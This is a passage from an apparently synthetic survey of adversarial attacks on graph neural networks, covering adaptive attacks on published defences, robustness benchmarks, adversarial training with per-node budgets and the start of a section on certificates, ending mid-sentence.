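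The preference for neighbours with few links is less general. *DeepInsight* (2021) found it in Nettack's attacks on CiteSeer, Cora and PubMed. On PolBlogs, Nettack instead tended to link the target to nodes that shared neighbours with it. *DeepInsight* attributes the difference to the density of PolBlogs, where suitable nodes with few links are hard to find. Density can't be the whole explanation, because Nettack still chose neighbours with five links or fewer on FB100, which has far more links per node than PolBlogs.

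Some other attacks show no bias towards nodes with few links. *Adversarial Attack on Network Embeddings via Supervised Network Poisoning* (2021) introduced VIKING, an attack on methods that turn nodes into lists of numbers. Its edges on Cora involve nodes with few, moderate and many links, and are almost indistinguishable from ordinary edges in how many shortest paths run through them. Metattack's edges were only slightly skewed towards nodes with few links.

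The patterns change again when the model classifies whole graphs. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) found that the changed edges often lie close together and share end nodes, and that they tend to break up or alter communities. A filter that checks each edge separately would miss both patterns.

The evidence for the spectral pattern behind SVD-GCN also comes from Nettack, and the pattern may reflect how that attack chooses edges more than what makes an edge harmful. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes it as a common weakness that researchers find a property separating one attack's edges from genuine ones and build a filter around it. An attacker who knows the filter can search only among the edges that pass it.

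## Tests of defences: informed attackers and common benchmarks

Most early tests of defences used transfer attacks, in which researchers found edges that fooled an ordinary GCN and then checked whether the defended model resisted the same edges. These tests left out adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Against adaptive attacks, the best-known defences lose most of their advantage over an undefended GCN, although some still do well against attackers who don't know about them.

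Defences for image classifiers had already failed against informed attackers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences. Most of the nine had made gradients useless to the attacker without making the model robust.

### Seven defences, attacked on their own terms

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 published defences into those that clean the graph, those that change the training and those that change the model. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited of each type: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and the Soft Median with graph diffusion. They left out defences that train on attacked graphs.

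Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with 10% of the nodes labelled for training. They took both graphs from Nettack's published code, where Cora-ML has 5,069 edges, the same number as in the Nettack slides. The larger number in the Nettack paper is probably for a different version of the graph.

The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Attacks on single nodes could change up to twice as many edges as the target had, and the targets were papers with 1 to 25 edges.

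Adapting an attack to a defence often required fixing its gradients. GNNGuard drops any edge whose ends have a similarity below 0.1, so the gradient for such an edge is zero and the attacker can't tell whether it would be worth adding. Mujkanovic and colleagues removed this cutoff from the gradient calculation and raised a tiny constant that had caused numerical instability. For Pro-GNN, their first poisoned graphs worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. They solved this by training several copies of the model and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step. In every case, they measured the damage on the unmodified defence.

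The best attack on a single node was often the simplest. It tries every possible change to the links of the target and its neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the most harmful change. The attack doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by disrupting them.

### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

Against SVD-GCN, Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes. Gradients don't help an attacker much either, because tiny changes to the graph can greatly change the gradient of the singular value decomposition.

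The adapted attack avoids differentiating the decomposition. It leaves the approximation of the clean graph fixed and estimates how much of each new edge would survive. Write δA for the attacker's changes. The attack replaces

LRA(A + δA) with LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

where LRA is the low-rank approximation and ∘ multiplies matching entries. To find W, the attacker gives each node a score, the sum of its squared entries in the singular vectors that the defence keeps. W(i, j) is the average of the scores of nodes i and j.

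Suppose a graph consists of two hubs, each linked to nine nodes that have no other links. Its adjacency matrix has four nonzero singular values. If the defence keeps those four components, each hub has a score of 1 and every other node has a score of 1/9. An edge between the hubs gets a weight of 1, and an edge between outer nodes of different hubs gets 0.11. The estimate is exact for the edge between the hubs, which the approximation preserves completely, but it is only a rough guide in general.

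The attack's edges on the real graphs follow the same pattern and join nodes with very many links. Changing 2% of Cora-ML's edges (about 101) reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The defence made the model far more fragile than an ordinary GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can change the graph's large singular values. This finding undermines the observation behind SVD-GCN, which linked attacks to small singular values.

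Finding a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. Jaccard-GCN was easy to attack because the attacker only has to avoid edges that the defence would delete.

### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradient through training with PGD's fractional edges. Unlike Metattack, the resulting attack, Meta-PGD, can reverse an early choice:

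1. Give every pair of nodes a fractional flip value, as in PGD. Starting from another attack's changes can work better than starting from zero.
2. Train the model on the resulting fractional graph.
3. Differentiate the attack loss with respect to these values, through all the training steps, and move the values in the direction that raises it.
4. Project the values back onto the budget and return to step 2.
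5. After a fixed number of rounds, draw 100 graphs within the budget, as in PGD, and keep the most damaging.

The attacker can use the defended model in step 2, which makes the attack adaptive. Some defences require further changes to the attack. For example, GRAND's random changes during training make the gradient noisy, so the attacker reuses the same random choices in every round.

### A score for a whole range of budgets

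A defence can look good at one attack budget and bad at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges, using the strongest attack at each budget, and measured the area under the curve.

For global attacks, the relative area under the curve (RAUC) counts only the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget that lies above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links. Once the curve falls below that level, the operator would do better to discard the graph, so larger budgets no longer matter. A score of 0% matches the network without links, and 100% means perfect accuracy.

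Suppose a network that doesn't use the graph's links is 60% accurate. A GCN starts at 84% and falls in a straight line to 60% when 12% of the edges have changed. The area between that line and the 60% level is ½ × 24 × 12 = 144. A defended model that falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% over the same budget has an area of 120. Its score is a sixth lower because it is less accurate on the clean graph and withstands no more edge changes before reaching 60%.

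### What remained of the defences

Robustness, measured by these areas, was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transfer attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative loss of area, not a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy, and SVD-GCN's collapse raises the average drop.

Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND held up better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

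Many of the defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues made the comparison more favourable to them by tuning them to resist the adaptive attacks. They tuned the GCN too. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. Several groups had spent years designing attacks for GCNs, whereas the attacks on the defences were new. The defences' true robustness is therefore probably further below the measured figures than the GCN's is.

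More accurate models also tended to be more robust, which fits Gosch and colleagues' argument that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. But the robustness measure itself produces part of this pattern, because a model that starts with higher accuracy has more area under its curve.

The attacker adapted its choice of edges to each defence. Against GNNGuard, the attacks linked nodes with very similar features and relied more on deletions. Against Jaccard-GCN, they linked papers that had at least some words in common. But those edges joined different classes as often as the edges in attacks on an ordinary GCN, so the filter didn't stop the attacker from using the most harmful kind of link.

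Mujkanovic and colleagues built a counterpart to Jaccard-GCN for continuous features and tested it on arXiv, a graph of 169,000 papers. There too, the defence helped against edges transferred from an attack on another model, but it did slightly worse than a GCN when they ran PR-BCD directly on the defended model. That result comes from a single training run.

### A reusable set of altered graphs

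Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks as a quick test. Researchers can run a new defence on each graph, and if any graph removes the defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case.

This works because some attacks transfer well. Graphs designed to poison Pro-GNN also harmed many of the other models. But in 15 of 16 comparisons on Cora-ML, the attack designed for a model harmed it more than any attack designed for another model.

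Passing is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. If SVD-GCN were new and the collection lacked the graphs designed against it, SVD-GCN would partly pass, even though it collapses under the adaptive attack designed for it. Researchers can also tune a defence to a fixed collection, as earlier researchers fitted their filters to Nettack's edges.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Papers also use different graphs, budgets and targets, a problem that a common benchmark addresses. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) fixed one set of rules in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* and published leaderboards for attacks and defences.

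Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, but doesn't know the model and can query it only a limited number of times. The attacker either changes edges or adds nodes, after the model has been trained on trusted data. They argue that this is the usual situation in practice, where a company has already trained its model and keeps the details secret. The test nodes are new to the model, so a defender can't succeed by memorising which nodes are genuine, which was possible in a 2020 competition on injected nodes.

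The five graphs range from 2,680 to 659,574 nodes. For each, Zheng and colleagues ranked the nodes by their number of links, removed the top and bottom 5%, and divided the rest into three equal groups. They drew a test set from each group so readers can see how much an attack depends on poorly connected targets.

The attacks that most harm a defence count most towards its score. The weights are proportional to 1/i², where i is the attack's rank by damage. With five attacks plus the clean graph, the worst result has about two thirds of the total weight.

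The next table gives accuracy on the largest graph, a network of academic papers, when TDGIA adds nodes. Layer normalisation rescales each node's list of numbers in every layer, which limits extreme values. Adversarial training adds attacked examples during training.

| Model | Few links: clean | Few links: attacked | Many links: clean | Many links: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 59.9 | 42.4 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
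| GAT with layer normalisation | 60.8 | 43.9 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| GAT with adversarial training | 59.7 | 59.5 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

The attack lowered GAT's accuracy by 17 points on poorly connected nodes and by less than one point on well-connected nodes. Adversarial training removed almost all the damage. Zheng and colleagues found that two simple methods, adversarial training and layer normalisation, beat several purpose-built defences, and they recommend both as baselines. However, layer normalisation barely helped GAT on this graph.

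These are transfer attacks, so the last row doesn't show how the model would fare if TDGIA were optimised against it. Zheng and colleagues accept that a defence can't stay secret for ever and should keep some robustness when attackers learn about it. They therefore run each defence against many attacks, which rewards general methods, but none of the attacks is designed for the particular defence being tested.

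### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues extended the comparison to single-target attacks, poisoning and heterophilous graphs. They ran six attacks and a simple baseline against four undefended models and nine defences, on six graphs, with budgets of one to five edges. The study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to tune the models. Results on the five smaller graphs are averages over five random splits, with three runs per split.

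The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after an evasion attack changed one edge. PR-BCD here attacks a separately trained GCN, and the changes it finds are then applied to the model being tested.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Squirrel, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 47.7 |
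| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

PR-BCD leads when the budget is one edge, but Nettack overtakes it at larger budgets. On the three homophilous graphs, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 evasion cases with two to five changes. On the two heterophilous graphs, it ranked sixth of the seven attacks against undefended models and last against defended ones. Other methods fooled the GCN on most Squirrel targets with one edge, so the weakness is specific to Nettack and not a result of the graph being hard to attack.

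Among the undefended models, GraphSAGE resisted Nettack best on homophilous graphs, which fits Zhu and colleagues' advice to keep a node's own features separate.

### A baseline that almost ignores the model

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate model. Each change is equally likely to add or remove a link. To add a link, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it randomly samples some of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total of feature values.

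The attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on homophilous graphs. Ngo and colleagues report that it was the best attack against defended models in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It won 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND but came last every time against Jaccard-GCN.

Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how much progress the more elaborate attacks represent. The result also reflects how the attacks were tested, because an optimised attack that loses to near-random changes was probably optimised against the wrong model. The gradient attacks selected edges to fool an undefended model, and a defence may remove exactly those edges while missing an odd link to a hub. The 2022 attack on SVD-GCN also favoured hubs, but by design, based on an analysis of what the defence would let through.

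### Choosing the targets

Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets instead of Nettack's usual 40: ten each with the most links, the fewest links, the highest margins and the lowest margins, plus ten chosen at random. Choosing some targets by their number of links lowered the misclassification rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points overall and 15 points on PubMed, even though half of those targets had few links and were easy to attack.

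The low rates on the best-connected targets (0.05 to 0.28 without a defence) fit a broader pattern. The next table groups nodes by number of links and shows the share misclassified in each group, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over the four undefended models.

| Links of the target | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
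| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

In the 2022 study, attacks succeeded on the same share of nodes whether they had one link or five, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But the attacker could make more changes to better-connected nodes. With a budget equal to the number of links, the attacker gets five changes for a node with five links and one for a node with one. The two results are consistent if the number of changes needed grows in proportion to the number of links.

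Either kind of budget can be too large. Gosch and colleagues found that a node's correct label often changes after about as many edits as the node has links. The 2022 study allowed up to twice that number, and the 2026 study allowed five edits to nodes with a single link. In both studies, the model may therefore have been right to change its prediction in some of the attacks counted as successes.

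### Tuning the model under attack

Many studies attack a model with fixed settings, although a real operator would tune it first. Ngo and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models and found that tuning changed the misclassification rate by 5.2 points on average, in either direction. On GIN, an undefended model that sums the features of each node's neighbours, tuning changed the success rate of SGA's poisoning attack by about 15 points on average. Tuned models were usually easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, but on PubMed tuning made GraphSAGE more robust.

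Such differences are as large as many of the gaps between attacks in published comparisons. Tuning can also make the target less like the attacker's surrogate. The tuned GCN could have two, three or four layers and could combine neighbours' values by sum, mean or maximum. An attack designed for two layers of the usual weighted sum may then not account for important effects.

### Few attacks finish on a larger graph

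Of the seven attacks, only PR-BCD, SGA and the baseline finished within 120 hours on the arXiv dataset. FGA and PGD needed more than 100 GB of memory. With five changes to the graph, SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for the baseline.

Geisler and colleagues had found the opposite order on the arXiv dataset, with PR-BCD far ahead of SGA. The two studies used different budgets and also gave the attacker different knowledge. Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the model under attack, whereas Ngo and colleagues ran it on a surrogate. An attack that closely follows a model's gradients can lose more effectiveness when those gradients come from a different model.

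### Why GNNGuard does well in one study and badly in the other

GNNGuard gave little protection in 2022 tests, but in 2026 tests it was the best defence on homophilous graphs. With one changed edge, attackers fooled it on about 5% of targets by evasion and 6% by poisoning. With five changed edges, their average success rate was still below 18%.

The two studies tested GNNGuard against different edges. In the 2026 study, the attacker chose edges that would fool an ordinary model, without regard to GNNGuard's similarity rule. Such edges tend to join dissimilar papers, which GNNGuard is designed to detect. In the 2022 study, the attacker knew the rule and joined similar papers. GNNGuard can therefore stop most of the edges an uninformed attacker would add, but few of those an informed attacker would. The results don't conflict, but neither measures the defence's robustness in general.

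The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues can't settle the matter, because it excludes attacks designed to circumvent a defence's main mechanism. They did run PR-BCD directly on two defended models, RGCN and ElasticGNN (which smooths values across the graph while allowing sharp differences along a few edges), and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. They did not run it directly on GNNGuard.

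With two changes on Cora, the transferred attack fooled RGCN on 58.0% of targets and the adaptive attack on 49.3%. This is weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't help. A well-designed adaptive attack should never be weaker, since an attacker who knows the defence can always use the transferred edges. The result suggests that running an existing attack on the defended model isn't enough without repairing its gradients or adjusting its settings.

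### When zero misclassification means nothing

GNNGuard appears even more robust on Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, where no attack changed any prediction at any budget. This is because neighbouring pages have such different features that GNNGuard deletes every edge, so its predictions no longer depend on the links that the attacks change.

The measure does not show this failure because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, which leaves out the nodes that the model gets wrong on the clean graph. RAUC would give the same model a score of about zero, because it measures only what a model gains from using the graph.

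GNNGuard's figures on Squirrel are also odd. For six of the seven poisoning attacks, the misclassification rate was the same with five changed edges as with one, so something other than the attacker's changes probably explains the errors.

Under evasion attacks that changed one edge, RUNG's misclassification rate was 18.6% on homophilous graphs and 1.5% on heterophilous ones. Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs, but elsewhere they treat the same difference as a sign of instability. RUNG's distance cutoff may be discarding many genuine links on heterophilous graphs. Comparing its accuracy on these graphs before an attack with that of a neural network that ignores links would help to show which interpretation is right.

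### Which attacker to test against

Defences should be tested against attackers who know everything about them, because a defence that withstands such an attacker is less likely to fail against weaker ones. A defence that works only because the attacker chose edges for another model may fail once someone reads the paper that describes it. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that researchers should have to try seriously to break the defences they propose. This is a reasonable requirement for Jaccard-GCN, where it takes half an hour.

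The case for testing against limited attackers is that few real attackers have the trained weights, the whole graph and the labels. A defence that stops most transferred edges makes an attack harder, even if an expert could get past it. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree, for the same reason, that transfer attacks matter for security. Testing only the worst case could lead operators to reject a filter that needs little compute and would have stopped the attackers they actually face.

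The two kinds of test support different decisions. An operator facing spammers who don't know how its model works can reasonably try GNNGuard on a homophilous graph on the basis of the 2026 results. A bank that expects fraudsters to study its system for months should give more weight to the 2022 results. The bank's model is also hard to keep secret, because an attacker needs only to guess that it filters out dissimilar neighbours and then link similar nodes. If a researcher claims that a new defence is robust without specifying the attacker, the defence needs to pass the adaptive test.

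## Adversarial training on graphs

Adversarial training repeatedly runs an adaptive attack against the current model and trains the model to give the right labels on the attacked graph, rather than filtering out suspicious edges. It is one of the few defences for image classifiers that has held up over time. Its early results on graphs were misleading. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues traced much of the reported robustness to the way researchers had set up their tests.

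### One training round

Write G for the clean training graph, B(G) for the set of graphs the attacker can reach within the budget, and ℓ for the loss on one node. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ [ max over G̃ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G̃)ᵢ, yᵢ) ]

where the sum covers the labelled nodes. The inner problem is an evasion attack. The outer problem is ordinary training, but on the worst graph the attacker can find. Both are too hard to solve exactly, so Gosch and colleagues alternate between them:

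1. Train on the clean graph for ten steps, so that there is a sensible model to attack.
2. Attack the current model on the training graph, using 20 gradient steps.
3. Update the weights once on the attacked graph.
4. Attack the updated model on the validation graph, and save its weights if they give the lowest loss so far.
5. Return to step 2, starting again from the clean graph, until the loss stops improving.

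For feature attacks, the exact formula behind SepAttack could replace the search in step 2.

### A perfect defence that only remembers

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for graph neural networks. All of them tested it transductively, with the test nodes already in the training graph.

In this setting, there is a trivial way to become perfectly robust. Take any model f and add a program that stores the training graph. Whatever graph arrives at test time, the program discards it and runs f on the stored copy. Call the result f̃. If L_clean is the number of test nodes a model misclassifies on the clean graph, and L_adv is the largest number an attacker can cause, then

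L_adv(f̃) = L_clean(f̃) = L_clean(f)

The attacker achieves nothing, and accuracy on the clean graph stays the same.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that no amount of adversarial training can beat this trick. Let f\* be the model with the lowest clean error. For any model f,

L_adv(f) ≥ L_clean(f) ≥ L_clean(f\*) = L_adv(f̃\*)

The first inequality holds because the attacker may leave the graph unchanged, and the second holds because f\* has the lowest clean error. The final equality follows from applying the earlier result to f\*. Ordinary training plus a stored file therefore solves the min-max problem for the test nodes.

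Such a model would be useless in practice, because it also ignores every genuine change and can't label a paper that joins the network later. The proof doesn't hold in the inductive setting, where the stored graph doesn't contain the test nodes. It doesn't apply to poisoning either, because the operator may never have had a clean copy of the graph.

### Pseudo-labels that reveal the answers

The earlier papers didn't store the graph in this way, but many of them used self-training, which can have a similar effect. The operator trains a first model on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict labels for the rest. A new model then trains on all the nodes, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as correct. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the final model has already learned the first model's predictions for them on the clean graph.

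Xu and colleagues, who introduced the PGD attack, had combined self-training with adversarial training. To separate their effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with each method alone, and with both. The attacker could change 10% of the edges during training. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust than normal training did. The pattern was similar for other models, on CiteSeer, and with a smaller attack budget during training.

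Gosch and colleagues then showed that a model can learn the trivial solution by itself. They gave the attacker a training budget equal to 100% of the edges and used GPR-GNN, a model that can learn how much to rely on links. On Cora, its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD changed as many edges as the graph contains. The most harmful of four attacks lowered it only to 80.6%. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy rapidly.

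The defence appeared almost perfect because GPR-GNN had memorised which pseudo-label went with each paper's words, so it no longer needed the edges. An ordinary neural network that doesn't use the edges is far less accurate on Cora, but it doesn't get pseudo-labels for the test papers from a model that uses the edges.

### A model that can adjust how it uses links

As the first step in their remedy, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. On the smaller citation networks, they labelled 20 nodes per class for training and held out 10% of all nodes for testing. Self-training is legitimate in this setup because the pseudo-labels belong to nodes outside the test set.

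They kept GPR-GNN, since its flexibility is useful when it can't memorise the answers. The model computes

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H )

where H holds the class scores that a small neural network assigns to each node from its features alone. Each further power of Â brings in nodes one step further away, and training sets the weights γ. If only γ₀ is nonzero, the model ignores the links. A GCN's blending step has no such adjustable weights.

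The four-node graph used to explain Nettack shows why this helps. After the attacker adds t–x, the target's own words still give a margin of 1, but two rounds of blending give −0.35, so a model that uses only Â²H misclassifies the target. With γ₀ = γ₂ = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.35), or about 0.33, and the prediction is correct. Training on such attacks can teach the model to give more weight to the node itself. Flexibility alone isn't enough, since Zhu and colleagues had found GPR-GNN fragile after ordinary training.

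### LR-BCD: a limit for every node

Training against too strong an attacker can teach the model to ignore links altogether. Gosch and colleagues give the example of a 5% budget on Cora-ML, which they put at 798 changes. That figure appears to count each undirected edge twice, which would make the budget about 399 edges. This is still large for a network whose papers have 5.68 links on average. When the group ran PR-BCD, many of the nodes that became misclassified had more changed edges than original links.

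Their own attack, LR-BCD, adds a limit for each node. It works like PR-BCD but replaces the projection onto the budget with a greedy selection:

1. Sort the candidate edge changes by value, highest first.
2. Accept a change only if the total budget and the budgets of both its end nodes have room for it.
3. Deduct the change from all three budgets and move on to the next candidate.

Suppose the attacker may make two changes in total and at most one per node, and the candidates, from best to worst, are a–b, a–c and d–e. LR-BCD accepts a–b, rejects a–c because a has no budget left, and accepts d–e. Sorting takes little time, and memory use grows as in PR-BCD.

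Gosch and colleagues usually set a node's limit at half its number of links, rounded down. This is well below the number of changes at which a node's correct label tended to change in the synthetic graphs discussed earlier. But a node with one link then has a limit of zero, so LR-BCD can't add or remove any links there. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, and those with two or three can have only one change each. The attack therefore leaves alone many of the nodes that are usually easiest to fool. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose the best limits and leave the choice to experts in each application.

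### Accuracy on new nodes

The next table gives GPR-GNN's percentage accuracy on new nodes. In the adversarially trained version, LR-BCD could change 20% of the edges during training. The attacks in the last three columns also use LR-BCD, run directly on the model being tested. Their budget is 25% of half the sum of the test nodes' degrees, which on Cora-ML allows roughly 200 changes for about 280 papers.

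| Graph | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, self-training only | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 83.5 | 83.3 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| Cora | 81.8 | 82.4 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| CiteSeer | 74.2 | 73.7 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| PubMed | 78.8 | 80.5 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 72.8 | 73.3 | 49.7 | – | 62.8 |
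| Squirrel | 40.0 | 37.8 | 28.4 | – | 33.8 |

On the four citation networks, the adversarially trained model keeps most of its accuracy under attack and loses little or none on the clean graph. An ordinary GCN scores between 45% and 53% under the same attack. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, the gain is smaller and clean accuracy drops by about two points.

Self-training still accounts for much of the improvement, even though it can no longer reveal the test labels. The adversarially trained models in the first four rows also used self-training, while the ordinary ones did not. On CiteSeer, self-training raised accuracy under attack by 12.9 points, and adversarial training added another 6.4. On PubMed, the corresponding gains were 7.8 and 12.9. The 2.4 points that adversarial training added on Cora could easily be due to chance, because the results are averaged over only three splits.

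The comparison with other defences also mixes the effect of adversarial training with that of self-training. On CiteSeer, the adversarially trained GPR-GNN scored 70.1% under this attack and the Soft Median scored 61.5%, but the Soft Median had no self-training. GPR-GNN with self-training and no adversarial training scored 63.7%.

Adversarial training helps more when the model is flexible. On CiteSeer, a self-trained GCN had an accuracy of 45.5% under a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget. Adding adversarial training with the same attack lowered this to 43.8%, but it raised GAT from 48.0% to 59.8% and GPR-GNN from 57.6% to 64.3%. Unlike GAT, a GCN can't learn to give less weight to a neighbour added by an attack, so training it on attacked graphs helps little.

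### What the limits change

Per-node limits seem to affect how GPR-GNN uses the graph, judging by its learned weights. After training against PR-BCD, which has no such limits, the model put most of its weight on γ₀ and γ₂ and almost none on the odd-numbered terms. Gosch and colleagues interpret this as the model relying mainly on a node's own features, since two steps can lead to a neighbour and back. On Karate Club, a small social network, the model almost ignored the links. After training against LR-BCD, which has per-node limits, it continued to use them. A model that ignores links resists every structure attack, but it is over-robust.

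Training with the limits did not consistently improve robustness. Gosch and colleagues point out that on CiteSeer each version of GPR-GNN did best against the attack it had trained on. On the other three citation networks in the table, however, training against PR-BCD gave slightly higher accuracy even when the test attack was LR-BCD. On Cora, accuracy under LR-BCD was 72.1% after training against PR-BCD and 70.0% after training against LR-BCD. Training against LR-BCD did give higher clean accuracy on Cora, at 82.4% compared with 79.9%.

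### A larger graph and the cost

The benefit is much smaller on the larger arXiv graph. All its training nodes have labels, so self-training doesn't apply. The table compares GPR-GNN after ordinary training and after adversarial training with LR-BCD at a 5% budget.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| LR-BCD, 5% | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| PR-BCD, 5% | 54.0 | 53.4 |

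Adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.3 points against LR-BCD but lowered it by 0.6 points against PR-BCD and by one point on the clean graph. APPNP, a similar model with fixed weights for each distance, improved more under LR-BCD, from 52.4% to 56.5%, but its clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%.

Gosch and colleagues present the arXiv result more favourably. When they trained GPR-GNN with a 10% budget, an attacker needed twice as many changes to push its accuracy below that of a network without links as the ordinarily trained model required. But the ordinary model loses only 2.3 points of accuracy when the LR-BCD budget rises from 5% to 10%. When accuracy falls this slowly, a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the number of changes needed to reach a fixed threshold.

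Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training. Each round runs 20 attack steps on the training graph and another 20 on the validation graph for a single weight update. On the arXiv graph, a round took about ten seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take a little over eight hours. Training used less than 20 GB of memory, while the original method of Xu and colleagues would need several terabytes.

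### Attacks unlike those used in training

LR-BCD, PR-BCD and PGD all follow gradients, so a model might learn to resist only the edge changes that gradient-based attacks select. *EvA* provides a more independent test because it doesn't use gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge changes and measures the model's accuracy under each. It then keeps the most damaging sets, combines parts of them, replaces some edges at random and repeats the process.

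On new nodes in Cora-ML, with a 10% budget, EvA lowered an ordinary GPR-GNN's accuracy to 42.2%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 57.9%. After adversarial training with LR-BCD, accuracy was 56.6% under EvA and 66.9% under PR-BCD. The benefit of training therefore carried over to EvA, an attack very different from the one used in training, and was larger than under PR-BCD. But testing with PR-BCD alone would have overstated the trained model's robustness by about ten points.

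Training against EvA itself brought no clear advantage, although EvA is a stronger attack than LR-BCD at test time. With 5% of the edges changed, a GPR-GNN trained on EvA's changes scored 60.9% under EvA, compared with 63.4% for one trained on LR-BCD's changes.

### Newer ways to generate the changes

Some models need a new attack before adversarial training is possible. Graph transformers let every node use information from every other node, and they often describe a node's position by its link count or its shortest-path distances. These quantities jump when an edge appears, so the attacker has no useful gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) built smooth versions of these models that match the originals on graphs without fractional edges. For example, if a transformer has one vector for nodes with two links and another for nodes with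 three, a node with 2.3 links gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second.

Foth and colleagues used these attacks to halve some models' accuracy at detecting fake news, injecting nodes with a budget of 2% of the edges. Adversarial training with the same attacks made transformers substantially more robust. The team also found that flexible transformers can benefit more from such training than classic graph networks, which fits the contrast between GPR-GNN and the GCN.

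Adversarial training can also change what the attacker maximises. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, generate training graphs by increasing a measure of instability based on graph energy, the sum of the absolute values of the adjacency matrix's eigenvalues. They report better accuracy on new nodes than earlier adversarial training, both with and without an attack, on homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

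*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces PerturbEmbedding, which perturbs the embeddings that each layer passes on and leaves the edges unchanged. This avoids the difficulty of working with discrete edges, but a limit on the size of the perturbation doesn't translate directly into a number of edges. One false edge may change a poorly connected node's embedding far more than a hub's, so resistance to small perturbations of the embeddings doesn't guarantee resistance to a given edge budget.

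*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng et al., 2026) replaces the step-by-step attack with a second neural network, which estimates a flip probability for each pair of nodes from their features. A third network penalises graphs that look unrealistic. The classifier trains on the resulting graph, which has fractional edges like those in PGD. This avoids a new search in every round, but the training graphs differ from those produced by real attacks, which change whole edges.

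## Certificates: proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its developers can run, but a stronger attack may exist. A failed attack shows only that one search method found no way to change the prediction. On Cora-ML, for example, a GCN still classified 61% of targets correctly after the random changes that Zügner and colleagues tried, but only 1% after Nettack's changes.

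A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Attacks and certificates bound robustness from opposite sides. Suppose the best known attack changes the predictions for 40 nodes out of 100, and 35 of the others have certificates. Then between 35 and 60 nodes are robust. The remaining 25 are undecided, though a better attack or a better proof might settle them.

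Most certificates work with the worst-case margin,

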